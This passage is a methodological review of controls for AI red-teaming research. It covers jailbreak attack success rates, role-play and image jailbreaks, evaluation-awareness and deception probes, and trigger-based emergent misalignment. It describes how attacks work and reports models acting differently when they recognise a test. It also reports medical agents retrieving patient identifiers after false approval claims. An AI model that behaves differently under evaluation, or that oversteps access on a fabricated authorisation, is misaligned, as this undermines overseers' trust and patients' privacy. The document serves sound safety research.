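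In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) varied format and context separately. The test material was benchmark questions, ordinary chat requests, chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from MuTual, a benchmark built from conversations. The ordinary chat requests were originally less than half as long as the benchmark questions, and Devbunova matched the two sets for length. The rewritten requests remained slightly longer and the opening lines shorter, so length is controlled only in the main comparison.

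A standard probe was trained only on benchmark questions and ordinary chat requests, while a paired probe was trained on all four groups so that format no longer predicted the label. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe on Llama 3.1 8B classified as evaluation.

| Prompts | Correct label | Standard probe | Paired probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | Evaluation | 98.8% | 98.5% |
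| Opening lines from MuTual | Evaluation | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Chat requests | Deployment | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Chat requests rewritten as benchmark questions | Deployment | 94.5% | 7.2% |

Rewriting a chat request as a benchmark question was enough for the standard probe to classify it as a test, but using a formal academic tone without the benchmark layout had almost no effect. Devbunova concludes that standard probes mainly track benchmark structure. One objection is that layout is reasonable evidence of a test. A person who saw a question with four lettered options would probably suspect an exam, and the "correct" label depends only on where the request came from.

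Devbunova also concludes that the paired probe learned the underlying concept of evaluation, but the evidence for this is weaker. The probe was tested on new prompts from the same four groups it had trained on, so it could have succeeded by recognising their sources, as Fomin's results would suggest. The opening lines of conversation from MuTual contain little to indicate a test, yet the probe classified all of them as evaluation. It classified none of 920 requests from AdvBench and HarmBench that way, although both are test sets.

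Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability*, asked models whether each of Devbunova's prompts was an evaluation, and scored their answers rather than their activations. The best model had an AUROC of 0.622. Gemma 2 9B fell from 0.676 on ordinary chat transcripts to 0.508 on these prompts, and Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.644 to 0.491. Both scores on these prompts are near chance, so the two models had apparently been relying on format.

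Nayan and colleagues say that Devbunova's paired probe recovered a genuine context signal, and they add evidence from their own probes. They trained these on a different dataset, SAD, whose questions look like either tests or real use, and tested them on reworded versions of held-out questions. The probes' AUROC stayed at 0.98 or higher, even on rewordings that cut Gemma 2 9B's own accuracy from 57.5% to 33.8%. Nayan and colleagues conclude that the model's internal signal doesn't depend on format.

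In both studies, format explains much of the apparent awareness. Their results differ on whether an ordinary probe, trained without balancing format against context, can find a signal that survives a change of format. Devbunova's couldn't when chat requests were put into a benchmark layout. Nayan and colleagues report success with reworded SAD questions, but rewording is a milder change, and they don't report testing the same probes on Devbunova's prompts. Their probes built from general contrasts between evaluation and deployment reached at most 0.86 on SAD, so some of the 0.98 may come from clues specific to that dataset.

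Labels are a problem for all of this work, because a prompt's source doesn't show whether the model recognised it as a test. In *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Qwen3.5-27B to put a section sign in its answer when it recognised a test, without mentioning this in its reasoning. They tried ten probes and two other kinds of method, all built on the original model, and none reliably predicted the sign from earlier activations.

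The sign may depend partly on format. When the prompt identified the model as one that uses the sign but didn't mention a test, the sign appeared in 99.7% of answers to MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, and in 5.0% of answers to HarmBench. When the prompt also said that this was an evaluation, the HarmBench figure rose to 94.3%, so the sign doesn't depend on format alone.

### Conversation length as a clue

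Detectors that monitor whole conversations have a similar problem with length. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, studied 7,525 automated attacks in which one model tried to lead another towards a harmful answer over up to eight exchanges. They converted every message into an embedding, treated the conversation as a path through these points, and trained classifiers to tell from the path's shape whether the attack had succeeded. The classifiers used only the text, not the target model's activations. All the conversations were attacks, so the classifiers were not trained to tell attacks from harmless chats.

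The classifier's AUROC was 0.991, and its most important feature was the number of turns. Successful attacks stopped as soon as they worked, after 3.3 turns on average, while failed ones continued to the limit of eight. Removing the turn count left the AUROC at 0.991, because the total length of the path increases with every message and so gave the classifier almost the same information. A monitor couldn't use either feature to stop an attack in progress, because their final values aren't available until the conversation ends.

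Ozmen and Majumdar then kept only conversations that had reached six turns and cut them all to that length. The AUROC fell to between 0.653 and 0.700, depending on the embedding and classifier, which is still better than chance, but about 70% of the predicted successes were wrong. The fall doesn't isolate the effect of length, because the filter also removed most successful attacks, which had ended before the sixth turn. This lowered the share of successes from 69.6% to 21.9%, and the attacks that take six turns to work may be harder to recognise.

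Ozmen and Majumdar recommend reporting results both with and without length matching and treating the gap as a sign of how serious the confound is. This is good advice for any comparison of conversations, provided the researcher also reports how many conversations of each kind remain after length matching.

Matching attacks and harmless conversations on length doesn't remove other differences between them. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (2026) compared 750 attacks with 132 harmless conversations, all three turns long. One detector measured how far a conversation moved from its opening message, and the harmless conversations changed topic more. Its AUROC was 0.083, meaning that when an attack was paired with a harmless conversation, the harmless one nearly always got the higher risk score.

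Another detector, which corrected for length, reached an AUROC of 0.9917 on the same conversations. But the attacks came from one dataset and the harmless conversations from another, so the detector could have learned to tell the datasets apart. The paper also reports that this detector flagged 45% of the harmless conversations at a threshold that caught 90% of the attacks. If both results come from the same scores, they are incompatible, because a detector with those rates can have an AUROC of at most about 0.955.

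### What activations can and cannot show

Internal evidence is most useful when two explanations predict the same behaviour. For example, a model that answers a harmful request may have missed the harm, or detected it and failed to refuse. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tried to distinguish these cases by comparing activations at the last token of the user's request and at the last token of the markers that the chat software adds after it. At the end of the request, activations for harmful requests that the model answered were, on average, closer to those for other harmful requests than to those for harmless ones. At the end of the markers, they were closer to those for harmless requests that the model had answered. This suggests that the model detects harm before it determines whether to refuse.

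The harmful requests in that experiment came from AdvBench and two similar sets, and the harmless ones from Alpaca, so part of the difference could be due to format. A steering test provides better evidence. The experimenters followed each harmless request with a question about whether it could cause harm, and the model would normally answer no. Adding the harmfulness direction to the activations tended to change the answer to yes, while adding the refusal direction tended to leave it as no. A direction that represented only the phrasing of AdvBench requests would be unlikely to change the answer to yes.

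Steering can show that a direction affects behaviour without showing what the direction represents. Klerings and colleagues faced the same problem when they amplified an imperative feature. When Nayan and colleagues steered Llama 3.1 8B along their evaluation direction, the success rate of harmful requests changed by 7.5 points, while random directions had no such effect. Steering towards "evaluation" made the model less safe, but telling 35 models that a grader would assess the response lowered average compliance by 4.8 points. The direction may therefore represent something other than the belief that a test is under way, although the steering result comes from only one model.

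A probe shows even less about cause, because it can detect information that the model never uses. It may also detect a related concept instead of the intended one. *Position* (2026), a critique of research that attributes human-like motives to models, found that existing deception probes often raised false alarms on sarcasm, translation and rehearsed lines, where the model produced false statements without intent to deceive. *Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) found that adding four writing styles to the training data helped such probes work on styles absent from that data. But some of the probes detected that the prompt called for deception, whether or not the model went on to deceive.

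Probe results on jailbreaks therefore need their own controls. Suppose setting a harmful request inside a story lowers a probe's harm score. The story may have hidden the harm from the model, or a probe trained on short commands might give any story a low score. Putting a harmless request in the same story would help distinguish these explanations. If the harmful version still scores as far above the harmless one as it did without the story, the two requests are still distinguishable in the model's activations, and the lower score probably reflects the format.

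## Controls that separate the explanations

A control is a version of the attacked prompt that lacks the feature an explanation depends on. If the attack success rate stays the same without that feature, the attack did not need it. If the rate falls, the result is consistent with the explanation, but also with any other explanation that depends on something else the control removed. No control removes exactly one thing, so a tester has to know what else each one changes.

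The table shows six controls for a harmless role-play prompt, which puts the sentence "You are a retired baker teaching an apprentice" before a request. Each control replaces that sentence and leaves the request unchanged.

| Control | Replacement for the role-play sentence | Explanation it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Length-matched neutral text | The canal opened in spring and carried coal. | The extra length is enough |
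| Scrambled text | an baker retired apprentice are teaching You a | The words are enough in any order |
| Random tokens | ox lum Tuesday rive 47 ench paper soft | Any disturbance is enough, given enough tries |
| Paraphrase | Imagine that you once ran a bakery and now train a beginner. | The exact wording is responsible |
| Same form, different meaning | You are a nervous tourist photographing a cathedral. | The sentence pattern is enough |
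| Same words, swapped roles | You are an apprentice teaching a retired baker. | The words are enough, whoever does what |

### Neutral text of the same length

A length-matched control replaces the attack's added text with a harmless passage that has the same number of tokens under the target model's tokenizer. The tester puts the passage where the attack's text was and keeps the same line breaks and surrounding instructions. If the attack success rate (ASR) stays high, the extra text or the change in the request's position was enough to make the attack succeed.

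A neutral passage, like the canal passage in the first invented example, also changes the vocabulary and subject, and may itself affect the results. In many-shot prompts, different fillers of equal length, including meaningless text, gave very different results, so a tester should use several passages and report how much the results vary between them.

A neutral baseline can also leave out too much. Sun, Kong and colleagues (2026), in *How LLMs Are Persuaded*, studied models that answer a multiple-choice question correctly but switch to a wrong answer after reading a persuasive appeal. Their baseline replaced the appeal with a neutral sentence and kept the question, the options and their order. When they looked inside the models for the cause of the switch, they found a few attention heads that copied whichever option they attended to. Earlier heads redirected this attention, and these attended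 mainly to keywords in the appeal, such as "Nigeria" in one example.

The neutral sentence removed both the argument and the keyword, which is a problem if the keyword causes most of the switches. A stricter baseline would name the wrong answer without arguing for it, for instance by remarking that Nigeria has a long coastline. If models switched just as often after that remark, the argument would have added nothing. This is plausible, since Khan and P found that a harmless sentence containing an option's name could have much of the effect of a command.

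Sun and colleagues also ran a task in which the model picks the best of four web documents. The persuasive version added an instruction to the end of one document, and the clean version added nothing. The comparison shows that the instruction changes the model's choice, but it doesn't control for length.

### Scrambled text and random tokens

To scramble an attack, the tester shuffles the added text but leaves the request readable, then averages the results over several random orders. If the scrambled version works as well as the original, the attack does not depend on the meaning of its sentences.

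Shuffled words still convey a topic. "Retired", "baker" and "apprentice" suggest a bakery in any order, so a high ASR after shuffling does not rule out that the topic made the request look innocent. A low ASR is also ambiguous, because a model may reply to garbled text by asking what the user means. Placing the same shuffled text before harmless requests would show how often that happens. The choice of unit to shuffle also matters. For the planted language trigger, shuffling words and shuffling tokens gave opposite results.

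Random tokens are a suitable control for attacks that use a machine-optimised string, because some of the string's success may come from the number of candidates tried rather than from the search method. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2025) includes a baseline that adds ten tokens drawn at random from the model's vocabulary and redraws all ten until the attack succeeds or a budget of model calls runs out. This matches the length of one of the study's two optimised attacks, but the other adds 25 tokens and would need a 25-token baseline.

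Redrawing random strings can produce a high success rate even when each string rarely works. If each has a 1% chance of getting an answer, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in 128 draws is 1 − 0.99¹²⁸, or about 72%. An optimised attack that reached 75% after 128 rounds would barely beat this baseline, even though it would look impressive compared with a single plain request.

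The two searches must get the same amount of computation, because matching them by number of rounds would be unfair. In each round, a gradient-based search calculates which changes look promising and then tests a batch of them, which takes far more computation than one random draw. Howe and colleagues use the better measure, plotting the success of their optimised attacks against the computation each one uses.

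The random-token baseline also helps control for a selection effect. Among harmful requests, Howe and colleagues counted only those the model had refused before the attack, so the starting ASR is zero by construction. If the model samples its output, it would answer some of these requests on a simple retry. This raises the success rate of random tokens as much as that of the optimised string. A third arm that resends the plain request the same number of times would show how much of the baseline's success comes from retrying alone.

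Replacing the optimised string with random tokens removes both the optimisation and any content the string has, such as any tokens that specify a format or tone. Scrambling the optimised string keeps its tokens and changes only their order, so the two controls work best together.

### Paraphrases that keep the meaning

Paraphrasing an attack tests whether it depends on its exact wording. If the paraphrases work about as well as the original, a memorised phrase is unlikely to be the cause. A paraphrase has to change the wording substantially while keeping the meaning, and it is hard to decide which rewordings qualify.

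Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, set rules for this in advance. They tested whether medical AI agents look up patients' names, addresses and other identifiers for clinical questions that don't require them. Besides a direct request, they had six ways of pressing the agent, such as claiming urgency or falsely stating that someone had approved every look-up. They wrote four new versions of each of the six and admitted a version only if it met three criteria:

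- its embedding had a cosine similarity of at least 0.75 with that of the original
- GPT-5.4 gave it a score of at least 4 for keeping the persuasion strategy and the behaviour it was meant to produce
- the versions had a lexical diversity of at least 0.20, so that they were not near copies of one another

Each criterion covers a weakness of the others. Near copies score highest on embedding similarity, but the diversity rule is meant to exclude them. Embedding similarity also depends heavily on topic, so a version that mentions approval without claiming it might pass the similarity test but fail the rating.

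All 24 versions passed the filter, so it is unclear whether its thresholds would have rejected anything. A tester can check this by running deliberately bad paraphrases through the same filter, such as one that drops the claim of approval and one that changes only two words. The criteria also don't cover length, grammatical mood or explicitness, all of which paraphrasing can change.

In the three models that received every version, unnecessary look-ups tended to become rarer as the privacy instructions became stricter, however the user's message was worded, and some persisted under the strictest instructions. The pattern therefore doesn't depend on one phrase. Paraphrasing cannot show that the claim of approval itself caused the look-ups, because every version added text to the direct request. The evidence that it did comes from the other five ways of pressing the agent, which also added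 text but led to fewer look-ups. Outside a condition that told agents to gather everything, the three models looked up identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials after a false claim of approval and in 0.3% to 1.3% after a direct request. Length is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

A paraphrase that keeps the key words is a much weaker test. Saxena (2026), in *Semantic Containment as a Fundamental Property of Emergent Misalignment*, trained models on bad medical advice. Each training prompt ended with an instruction to respond only within start and end tags, and each bad answer appeared inside those tags. The models then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, but almost only when the prompt included the tag instruction.

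Saxena tested whether the models had learned the instruction's meaning or its exact wording. On Qwen 2.5 14B, 21.8% of answers were misaligned with the original instruction, 11.2% with a direct rephrasing and 10.0% with a vaguer one, compared with less than 0.2% without any instruction. Another version of the model learned to give misaligned answers when told to begin its answer with "it looks like a duck". It did so 17.5% of the time with that phrase, 23.8% with a variant about quacking, 17.5% with one about walking and 15.0% with one that said "probably a duck". Saxena concludes that the models respond to meaning rather than surface form.

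The results show that the effect does not require the exact string. But both rephrasings of the tag instruction name the same two tags, and every version of the other trigger contains the word "duck", so a model that reacted only to those words would produce the same pattern. The drop from 21.8% to about 10% also shows that the exact wording contributed substantially.

Rephrasing the instruction cannot rule out another possibility, that writing the opening tag itself triggers the bad advice. In training, the tag always came just before bad advice, so any instruction that gets the model to write it could have this effect, regardless of how the user asked for the tag. Two more conditions would help. One instructs the model to mark the beginning and end of its answer with other symbols, which keeps much of the original instruction's meaning without the tags. The other instructs the model not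 to use the tags, which keeps the instruction's words but reverses its meaning.

### Changed meaning in the same form

That last condition is one of a family of controls in which the tester keeps a text's sentence pattern, length and layout but replaces its content, ideally with words of similar length and frequency. If the attack success rate stays high, the form was enough for the attack to succeed. Wei and colleagues' inverted rules were this kind of control, as were the cleaned prompts Wang and colleagues used to test probes.

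New content brings new associations, and opposite content may push the model the other way, so a neutral version is useful as a third condition. Kim and Choi (2026) used all three conditions in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, which tested whether a preference can pass from one model to another through scores alone. A student model wrote lists of numbers or invented syllables, and a judge that preferred a certain animal scored them. Training on those scores moved the student's preference towards the judge's animal in 17 of 48 settings, although the lists never named an animal.

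In some settings, the judge's prompt began with a sentence saying that the judge loved the animal. When Kim and Choi changed "love" to "hate", the judge's scoring of number lists stayed largely the same. Each animal's name biased the judge towards larger or smaller numbers, and this bias came mostly from the presence of the name, not the stated attitude. In six settings, they also trained students with reworded judges. The preference passed on in five settings with "love", three with "hate" and two with a neutral mention. Attitude may therefore have some effect, but six settings are too few to tell how much.

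Swapping roles is a stricter version of the same idea, because both prompts contain the same words. Kim and Choi compared a judge told "You like sloths. You dislike lemurs." with one told the reverse. The difference in scores that depended on the preferred animal was at most a fifth as large as with prompts about one animal, and most of what remained was specific to the wording. Equal vocabulary may not explain the whole reduction, because a prompt with one liked and one disliked animal may also convey a weaker preference than a prompt about a single animal.

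A role swap would be a good test of attacks that claim permission. "The supervisor approved the assistant's plan" gives an assistant permission, while "The assistant approved the supervisor's plan" does not. A model that complied equally after both would be reacting to the words rather than to who approved whose plan, as the language models in McCoy and colleagues' test did when subject and object changed places. The swap also changes which noun comes first, and one version is often less plausible. A tester can control for word order by writing each version in both active and passive voice, but the difference in plausibility is harder to remove.

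### Testing two features together

These controls remove one feature at a time, which can mislead when features interact. If either of two features is enough for the attack to work, removing one leaves the attack success rate unchanged, so each looks irrelevant. If the attack needs both, removing either one makes it fail, so each looks like the whole cause. A factorial design avoids this by testing every combination of present and absent features.

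Here is an invented example. A tester places each harmful request after either a story or neutral text of the same length, and words it as either a command or a question. These are the resulting success rates:

| | Imperative | Question |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral text | 5% | 30% |
| Story | 12% | 60% |

The story adds 12 − 5 = 7 points when the request is a command and 60 − 30 = 30 points when it is a question. The question form adds 30 − 5 = 25 points after neutral text and 60 − 12 = 48 points after the story. The interaction is the difference between the two effects of the story, and it comes out the same from the two effects of phrasing:

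interaction = 30 − 7 = 48 − 25 = 23 points

Many attack studies would compare only two of these cells, a plain command and a story that ends in a question. They would report a rise from 5% to 60% and attribute all 55 points to the story. The full table divides those points into 7 for the story alone, 25 for the question form alone and 23 that appear only when both are present. No one can say how much of the 23 is due to the story. Averaging each factor's effect with and without the other gives 18.5 points to the story and 36.5 to the question form, but this just splits the 23 points in half.

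Whether there is an interaction can also depend on the scale. The story multiplies the odds of success by 2.6 for commands and by 3.5 for questions, a much smaller contrast than the increases of 7 and 30 percentage points. A model that refuses by the additive rule described earlier could produce a table like this one. An interaction measured in percentage points shows that the features' effects on the ASR aren't additive, but it doesn't show that the model responds specially to the combination.

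Interactions need a lot of data, because the error in all four cells contributes. If p is the success rate in a cell and each cell has n independent requests, the 95% interval is

±1.96 × √[ Σ p(1 − p) / n ]

With 200 requests per cell, the margin of error on the interaction is about 11 points, so the interaction lies between 12 and 34 points. With 20 per cell, the margin is about 34 points, and the tester could not tell whether the interaction is positive. For the same number of requests, the interval on the story's average effect is half as wide, so measuring the interaction with equal precision takes four times as many requests.

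The formula assumes that the requests in different cells are unrelated. Usually a tester puts the same requests through every condition, and a request that succeeds in one is more likely to succeed in another. The analysis should then start from each request. Scoring a success as 1 and a failure as 0, the tester calculates

d = (story, question) − (neutral, question) − (story, imperative) + (neutral, imperative)

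for each request and averages the results. The average is still 23 points, but its uncertainty now comes from how much d varies between requests, so differences in how hard the requests are largely cancel. In the tidiest case, where any request that succeeds in one condition also succeeds in every condition with a higher success rate, the interval with 200 requests narrows from ±11 to about ±8.

Ignoring the pairing can also make results look too precise. Twenty requests in ten paraphrases each make 200 prompts, but if paraphrases of the same request tend to succeed or fail together, the prompts carry much less information than 200 separate requests. Lee and colleagues handled this by resampling. They repeatedly drew 100 patients with replacement from their 100, kept all of each patient's trials together, and recalculated the rates. Their intervals were narrower than the usual formula would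 give, because every patient went through the same conditions and the patients differed little. The intervals account for uncertainty from the choice of patients, but not from the choice of the nine clinical tasks.

### Three parts of a role-play prompt

Chowdhury, Chang and Li (2026), in *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks*, ran a factorial test of role-play attacks. They wrote four role-play prompts and divided each into three parts: a persona before the request, a scenario around it, and closing instructions about the task, its rules and the answer format. They tested all eight combinations of these parts on 257 requests from AdvBench and 200 from HarmBench, keeping the request and the wording of the remaining parts the same.

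A judge labelled each response as a refusal, a harmful answer or neither. The table gives averages over the four role-play prompts, both test sets and three models (Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B).

| Parts included | Refusals | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 13.9% |
| Persona | 73.3% | 17.7% |
| Scenario | 64.0% | 19.3% |
| Closing instructions | 64.6% | 26.4% |
| Persona and scenario | 23.6% | 50.5% |
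| Persona and closing instructions | 40.3% | 50.9% |
| Scenario and closing instructions | 23.7% | 65.8% |
| All three | 4.4% | 80.2% |

The complete prompt raised the rate of harmful answers by 66 points, while its three parts raised it by only about 4, 5 and 12 points when used alone. The measured importance of a part also depends heavily on which comparison an ablation makes. Adding the persona to the bare request raised the rate by 4 points, and adding it to the scenario raised it by 31, while removing it from the complete prompt lowered the rate by 14.

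Chowdhury and colleagues included a fourth model, Qwen3 14B, when they estimated the interactions. Without a persona, the scenario and the closing instructions together gained 35.0 points more than the sum of their separate effects (95% interval 32.9 to 37.0). With a persona, they gained 9.2 points less than the sum (interval 6.9 to 11.4 points less).

A ceiling effect probably explains much of the negative figure. Across the three models in the table, the interaction with a persona is only 80.2 − 50.9 − 50.5 + 17.7 = −3.5 points, so Qwen3's must be about −26 to bring the four-model average to −9.2. Qwen3 gave harmful answers to about 92% of requests with the complete prompt, but if the effects had been additive, the rate would have been about 118%. Since a rate can't exceed 100%, the interaction had to be negative for Qwen3, whatever was happening inside the model.

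The narrow intervals also take the judge's labels as correct. The judge marked 9,302 of the 58,496 responses as uncertain, including 8,001 that it had labelled harmful. Chowdhury and colleagues worked out how far the estimates could move if every uncertain response, and every response labelled as neither harmful nor a refusal, might have the other label:

| Effect | Estimate | Range if these labels vary |
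|---|---|---|
| Adding the scenario to the closing instructions | +38.4 | +9.9 to +57.2 |
| Adding the closing instructions to the scenario | +53.7 | +17.9 to +66.1 |
| Adding the persona to both | +12.4 | −26.5 to +46.3 |
| Interaction without a persona | +35.0 | −10.2 to +64.4 |
| Interaction with a persona | −9.2 | −76.3 to +53.5 |

These ranges assume the worst case, in which all the errors push against the estimate, and real errors would rarely do that. Even so, only the two largest effects keep their sign across the whole range. The positive interaction is probably real, because the errors would have to be very lopsided to erase it. The negative interaction is too uncertain to rely on, particularly because there is no representative human audit of the final labels.

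The design shows that the parts work together but not which property of each part matters. Including any part makes the prompt longer, the scenario puts quotation marks around the request, and the closing instructions specify a detailed format. Replacing each part with neutral text of the same length, instead of deleting it, would separate the effect of its content from that of its length. The closing instructions may affect the quality of answers as well as whether the model refuses. Prompts with the scenario and closing instructions had almost the same refusal rate as prompts with the persona and scenario, but produced 15 points more harmful answers.

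Another part of the study has a confound. Role play cut average refusal rates there from 41.0–99.4% to 0–10.4%, depending on the model and test set. But on every model except Gemma, the plain prompts began with a system message, a standing instruction telling the model it was a helpful assistant, and the role-play prompts did not. Chowdhury and colleagues note this difference, and the factorial test kept the system message the same throughout.

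Chowdhury and colleagues also used paraphrases to test their suspicion that a group of attention heads in Llama 3.1 8B distinguishes acting out an activity from analysing it. They had already found that these heads helped the scenario work. Copying the heads' output from prompts that said to act into prompts that said to analyse changed the rate of harmful answers by 44 to 59 points, which was consistent with their suspicion. But copying between two wordings of the instruction to analyse also changed the rate, so they concluded that the effect depended on wording and did not isolate the distinction between acting and analysing.

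### One property at a time in images

Attacks that put harmful material into a picture have even more properties to vary. *Which Image Property Carries the Jailbreak?* (Chen, Dawoud and colleagues, 2026) examined four published families of such attacks on five main models, using 313 harmful requests and keeping the written instruction identical. Its control, much like neutral text, was an unrelated harmless picture. GPT-4o answered 1.3% of the bare requests, none with the harmless picture, and 28.4% with one of the attack images, so adding a picture was not enough by itself to make it answer.

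To find out which property of the image affected ASR, Chen and colleagues measured each version before sending it to a model. They recorded the number of tiles, how varied the pixels were, the compressed file size, whether the tiles were photographs or computer-generated, and how closely the image matched the request. They attribute a change in ASR to one property only if no other measured property changed with it. Otherwise they call the change jointly attributed and don't divide it among the properties.

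Most of their own comparisons failed this test:

| Change to the image | Model | Change in ASR | What moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| From one tile to twelve | Gemma 3 4B | +46 points | Tile count, pixel variety, file size and visibility of the harmful text |
| Random photographs in place of padding | Gemma 3 4B | +7.0 points | Pixel variety, file size and source of the tiles |
| Scenes related to the request in place of noise | Qwen3-VL-8B | +9.5 points | Pixel variety, file size, source of the tiles and match to the request |
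| Scenes made for other requests in place of related ones | Qwen3-VL-8B | −11.9 points | Match to the request |

In the top row, the harmful text was missing from the simplest picture and visible in the fullest, so the model could hardly have fulfilled the request when shown the simplest one. The row is therefore weaker evidence than it looks that complicated pictures distract a model's safety training, which was the explanation originally proposed for one of these attacks. Chen and colleagues then varied the number of different distracting regions while keeping the grid, the file size and the harmful text fixed. With one, three and nine regions, the ASR on Gemma was 46.0%, 46.0% and 45.4%. This rules out a large effect of variety among the distractors on that model. It doesn't settle whether the number of tiles matters, because the grid stayed the same.

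The comparison in the bottom row resembles a role swap. Chen and colleagues reassigned the scenes that an image generator had made for the requests, so that each request came with scenes made for other requests. Both conditions used the same scenes overall, with almost identical average pixel variety and file size. The drop of 11.9 points, with an interval of about 6 to 17, is therefore reasonable evidence that related scenes help the attack on that model. The other four main models showed no significant change, although the test could have missed effects smaller than about 6 to 10 points.

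Even here the cause is not fully clear. A picture made for another harmful request may make the model more likely to refuse, in which case the mismatched scenes lowered the ASR and the related ones did not raise it. Testing harmless generated scenes would distinguish these possibilities, but Chen and colleagues report that they did not run this control. The drop is also about as large as the typical disagreement between judges in their study, around 10 points. They also chose the rule's statistical test, which uses three responses per request, only after seeing results from one response per request.

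The rule depends on which properties are measured. In one comparison on Gemma, two ways of building the same kind of composite image had success rates of 60% and 41%, with one response per request. The versions differed in padding and borders, and white pixels filled 84% of one and 33% of the other. The 19-point gap is larger than the only effect attributed to a single property under the rule, and padding was not among the properties the study was designed to compare. Reusing the same pictures in both conditions, as the reassignment of scenes did, gives some protection against unmeasured properties.

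## Comparing and reporting attack success rates

A comparison of two attack success rates can be unfair even when the prompts are well controlled, because the tester also chooses a judge, a number of tries, a system prompt and a set of requests. Any of these choices can produce a gap between the rates that looks like an effect of the attack's content.

### When two rates are comparable

Chouldechova and colleagues treat the attack success rate (ASR) on a set of harmful requests, say 100, as an estimate of how likely the attack is to succeed on requests of that kind. This probability depends on what counts as success, which requests attackers might make, and what resources they have, including the number of tries.

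They argue that two attack success rates (ASRs) can be meaningfully compared if two conditions hold. Conceptual coherence requires that it makes sense to compare the probabilities that the ASRs estimate. Measurement validity requires that each ASR measures its probability accurately. A larger sample can't fix a failure of either condition, because it reduces only the error due to chance.

Chouldechova and colleagues give as an example of incoherence a 2023 comparison by Huang and colleagues on Llama 2 13B Chat. It reported a success rate of 89% for Huang and colleagues' own attack, which changes only the settings for choosing tokens, and 31% for GCG, which searches for a machine-optimised string. Huang and colleagues generated 392 responses to each request for their own attack, and a scoring model picked one for the judge. For GCG, they generated only one response per request. The 89% therefore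 estimates roughly how often at least one of 392 responses succeeds, while the 31% estimates how often a single response does. A request with a 1% chance of success per response has a 98% chance of at least one success in 392 responses. Chouldechova and colleagues suggest generating 392 responses for GCG too, one for each of 392 strings from its search.

Measurement validity can fail because of the requests themselves. The large comparison of jailbreaks discussed at the start included ten supposedly harmful requests about political activities, and reported an ASR of over 80% for them on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Chouldechova and colleagues found that answering would clearly break OpenAI's policy for only one of the ten, while seven were borderline and two were clearly allowed. A model that answers an allowed question hasn't failed, so the high ASR is weak evidence about the models' safety.

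### What the judge counts as success

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* tested eight attacks on three small open models, using 50 AdvBench requests and three kinds of judge. Keyword matching counted any response without a stock refusal phrase as a success. A trained classifier scored how risky the response was. A model judge, Qwen3-30B, followed written criteria on whether the response refused and how specific and convincing it was. The table gives average attack success rates over the three models for four of the attacks and for the plain requests.

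| Attack | Keyword matching | Trained classifier | Model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into low-resource languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Repeated rewording by another model | 91.3% | 46.0% | 20.7% |
| Nested science-fiction story | 66.0% | 0.0% | 37.3% |
| Persuasive arguments | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| None | 12.7% | 1.3% | 8.0% |

Low-resource languages are those with little text available for training, such as Zulu and Hmong. Translating requests into them ranked first among the eight attacks under keyword matching and last under the model judge. The researchers read 50 of Vicuna's responses and found that 31 just translated the request back into English. Keyword matching counts such a response as a success because it contains no refusal phrase, even though it gives no harmful help.

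Persuasion instead rose from seventh place to first, so whether it works better than translation depends on the judge. No judge was consistently the strictest, since the classifier gave the story attack a 0% success rate and the model judge gave it 37.3%.

The model judge is more believable than keyword matching on translation, but nobody checked it systematically against human labels. The same model also wrote the persuasive prompts, which may have biased its judgments of the responses. The attacks also had different numbers of tries. For example, the persuasion figure counts the best of five responses, while the story had only one. The researchers did not repeat the full experiment and don't claim that the differences are statistically significant.

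A judge's errors can create a difference between two models or two attacks that are equally good. If α is the true success rate, TPR the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and FPR the share of failures that it wrongly accepts, the expected result for one response per request is:

reported ASR = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Even if a judge is equally accurate on two models, it can distort the comparison between them when the balance between its two kinds of error differs. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, both models have a true ASR of 50%, and the judge classifies 80% of each model's responses correctly. For one model, the judge recognises 90% of successes and accepts 30% of failures as successes, which gives a reported ASR of 60%. For the other, it recognises 76% of successes and accepts 16% of failures, which gives 46%.

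The same bias can affect a comparison between an attack and its baseline. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that nonsense strings may make a model produce confused answers, which judges sometimes accept as harmful. The attack would then seem to work because it changed the style of the answers. To correct for this, a tester can have people label a sample of responses from each condition, estimate both error rates for that condition, and solve for the true rate:

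α = (reported ASR − FPR) / (TPR − FPR)

Judging errors also accumulate over repeated attempts. Suppose a judge wrongly accepts 2% of failed responses, and a request counts as a success if the judge accepts any of 50 responses. If the errors are independent, a request that never gets a harmful answer still has a 64% chance of counting as a success.

### Retries

If a request has a 5% chance of success on each independent try, the chance of at least one success in ten tries (ASR@10) is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A tester who gave the attack ten tries and the plain request one would report a gain of about 35 percentage points even if the attack's added text had no effect.

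That 40% is an upper limit on ASR@10 when the average success rate is 5%. If 5% of the requests always succeeded and the rest never did, ASR@10 would still be 5%. A tester therefore can't use the formula to correct a baseline measured with one try, and has to run the baseline ten times as well.

Chouldechova and colleagues varied how randomly a Llama 2 chat model chose its tokens. With one response per request, the ASR stayed near 20% except at the most random settings, but the share of requests with at least one success in 49 tries rose with randomness. The spread in difficulty across requests explains this difference. More random sampling lowered the success rate for many requests but raised it for others from almost zero to slightly above zero, and these small chances add up over 49 tries.

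Plain requests can succeed without unusual settings if enough responses are sampled. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* used the default setting of Ollama, a popular program for running open models. None of the 50 plain requests succeeded on Llama 2 7B with one response each, but with 100 responses each, the model judge found at least one success for 50% of them. An informal manual check put the figure at about 42%, while keyword matching gave 100%. In 2024, the Best-of-N method succeeded by repeatedly making random changes to a prompt, such as shuffling or capitalising letters, which add no argument or story.

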